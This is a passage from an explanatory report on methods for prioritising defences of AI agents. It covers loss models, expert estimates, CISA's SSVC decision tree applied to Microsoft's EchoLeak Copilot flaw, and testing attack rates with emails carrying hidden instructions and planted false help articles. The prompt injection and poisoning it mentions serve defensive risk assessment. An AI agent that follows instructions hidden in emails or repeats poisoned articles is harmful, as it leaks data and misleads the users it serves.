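The shape of a range can matter as much as the best guess. The researchers model quantities with a curve whose average is (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6. Suppose the shop thinks a successful attack most likely costs $50,000, but could cost from $10,000 to $300,000. The average is then $85,000, and the expected yearly loss is $340,000 instead of $200,000. The higher figure would change the shop's decision, because the redesign becomes worthwhile once disclosure losses exceed $275,000.

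This effect also caused an odd result in the trial, where Murray and colleagues found that AI made attacks less harmful in two of the nine scenarios. The simulated experts argued that AI tools could hinder an attacker, but they also gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the original estimates without AI. If the shop's range were $30,000 to $70,000 and the most likely loss stayed the same, the average would fall 41%, from $85,000 to $50,000.

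A loss model also has to keep each expert's estimates together, because averaging each input across experts can distort the predicted loss. Suppose one expert expects ten attackers and a 1% success rate, and another expects 30 attackers and a 3% success rate. If each attacker makes ten attempts and each success costs $50,000, the experts predict losses of $50,000 and $450,000, which average $250,000. Averaging their inputs first gives 20 attackers, a 2% success rate and a loss of only $200,000. The researchers avoid this error by taking all the inputs for each run from the same expert.

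The model still leaves out some connections. In the model, the number of attackers doesn't depend on the success rate, although more people would probably attack the shop if attacks succeeded more often. The ranges also describe uncertainty about the average, not how bad a single year could be, so the researchers recommend modelling rare disasters separately.

They advise against using their exact figures for decisions. The figures also describe the AI systems of October 2025, so they are out of date, though the method is less so.

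### SSVC: an action instead of a score

SSVC stands for Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization. It was designed for deciding how quickly to deal with a vulnerability, and different organisations can use different trees. CISA's version asks four questions:

1. Are attackers already exploiting the flaw, is there a public proof of concept, or neither?
2. Can an attacker automate the attack?
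3. Does the attacker gain partial or total control of the software or access to its information?
4. Is the possible effect on the organisation's mission and the public's well-being low, medium or high?

The answers lead to one of four actions. "Track" means fixing the flaw on the normal schedule, and "Track*" means doing the same but watching the flaw closely. "Attend" means fixing it sooner and involving supervisors. "Act" means fixing it as soon as possible and involving senior leaders.

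When Microsoft disclosed EchoLeak in June 2025, an assessor at an insurer that can't settle claims without Copilot could have answered the first question with "neither" or "proof of concept", because Microsoft knew of no attacks but the researchers had described the method. The attack looks automatable, because an attacker could send the same email to many workers and none of them had to click on anything. The attacker's access could be partial, because Copilot reads only what the worker can read, or total, because that may be everything Copilot holds. The effect on the insurer's mission is high.

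| Exploitation and access | If the attack is automatable | If it is not |
|---|---|---|
| Neither, partial | Attend | Track |
| Neither, total | Attend | Track* |
| Proof of concept, partial | Attend | Track* |
| Proof of concept, total | Attend | Attend |

The insurer should choose "Attend" however it answers the two debatable questions, so it only needs to check whether an attacker would have to tailor the email to each victim. If attackers were already using the flaw, the decision would be "Act". A company that uses Copilot only for brochures would rate the effect as low and get "Track" in all four automatable cases.

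SSVC avoids the problems of adding or multiplying labels because it uses a decision tree. But whoever drew the tree had to choose an action for each of the 36 combinations of answers, and another organisation could choose differently. The answers can also vary, as they did in Mansour Bahar and Wazan's small validation test.

The tree is also less helpful for choosing a control than for setting a deadline. Microsoft had already fixed EchoLeak when it disclosed the flaw, so the insurer had nothing to install, however urgent the rating. The tree wouldn't have helped the insurer decide whether to restrict Copilot's access to files in case someone found a similar flaw.

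### Which method is best for ranking controls?

| Method | Repeatability | Data needed | Use for ranking controls | Main judgement left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based framework | Same scores always give the same result, but two assessors agreed on only 60% of scores | Project files and an attack catalogue | Shows which missing controls keep an attack feasible | Impact, and how controls map to attacks |
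| MCP-in-SoS | High for the formula; the labels depend on the sample | Source code and two catalogues | Finds specific code to fix | Catalogue labels and substitutes for missing ones |
| Loss models and FAIR | The calculation repeats, but another panel may give very different inputs | Attack counts, test results, costs and expert estimates | Compares a control's savings with its cost | Quantities that nobody has measured |
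| SSVC | Same answers always give the same action | Exploitation reports and knowledge of the organisation | Sets the urgency, but doesn't choose the control | The tree and the answers |

None of the four methods estimates ease of implementation. Only a loss model can include it directly, because the team can subtract the cost of a control from the loss it prevents. For the other three, the team has to estimate effort separately and then combine that estimate with a level, an index or an action.

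A shop could also combine the methods by using SSVC for urgent flaws, scanning its code for missing authorisation, and saving the loss model for expensive decisions such as the redesign. Spending weeks collecting expert estimates for the loss model wouldn't make sense for a filter that takes two days to install.

### Is a dollar figure less subjective than a score?

If a manager thinks of an attack as "about a 4 out of 5" and writes down $50,000 because that sounds like a 4, the dollar figure contains no more information than the score. It may do more harm, because people tend to trust it more. Multiplying several such estimates also multiplies their errors. If each of the shop's three step probabilities should be 1.5 times as high, the expected loss is $675,000, not $200,000.

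The dollar model's advantage is that the shop can test it. The model assumes that the agent follows 10% of hidden instructions, so about 20 of 200 test emails should succeed. If 45 succeed, the 10% is far too low. Replacing it with 22.5% raises the expected loss to $450,000, enough to make the redesign worthwhile. The shop couldn't test a likelihood score of 4 this way, because the score doesn't predict how many emails will succeed.

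The shop can check the total too. If it averages four independent successful attacks a year, the chance of a year without any is about 2%. So if the shop sees none in a year, probably either the estimate is too high or the shop is missing attacks. It might be able to tell which from its logs.

This doesn't work for rare events. If poisoning has a 2% chance of succeeding each year, the shop has an 82% chance of seeing no case in ten years, so ten years without a case is weak evidence of safety. The shop can still test the individual steps. For example, it can plant a false help article on a test system and count how often the agent repeats it. The shop would still have to guess the loss from a real case, but it would know which part of its estimate was a guess.
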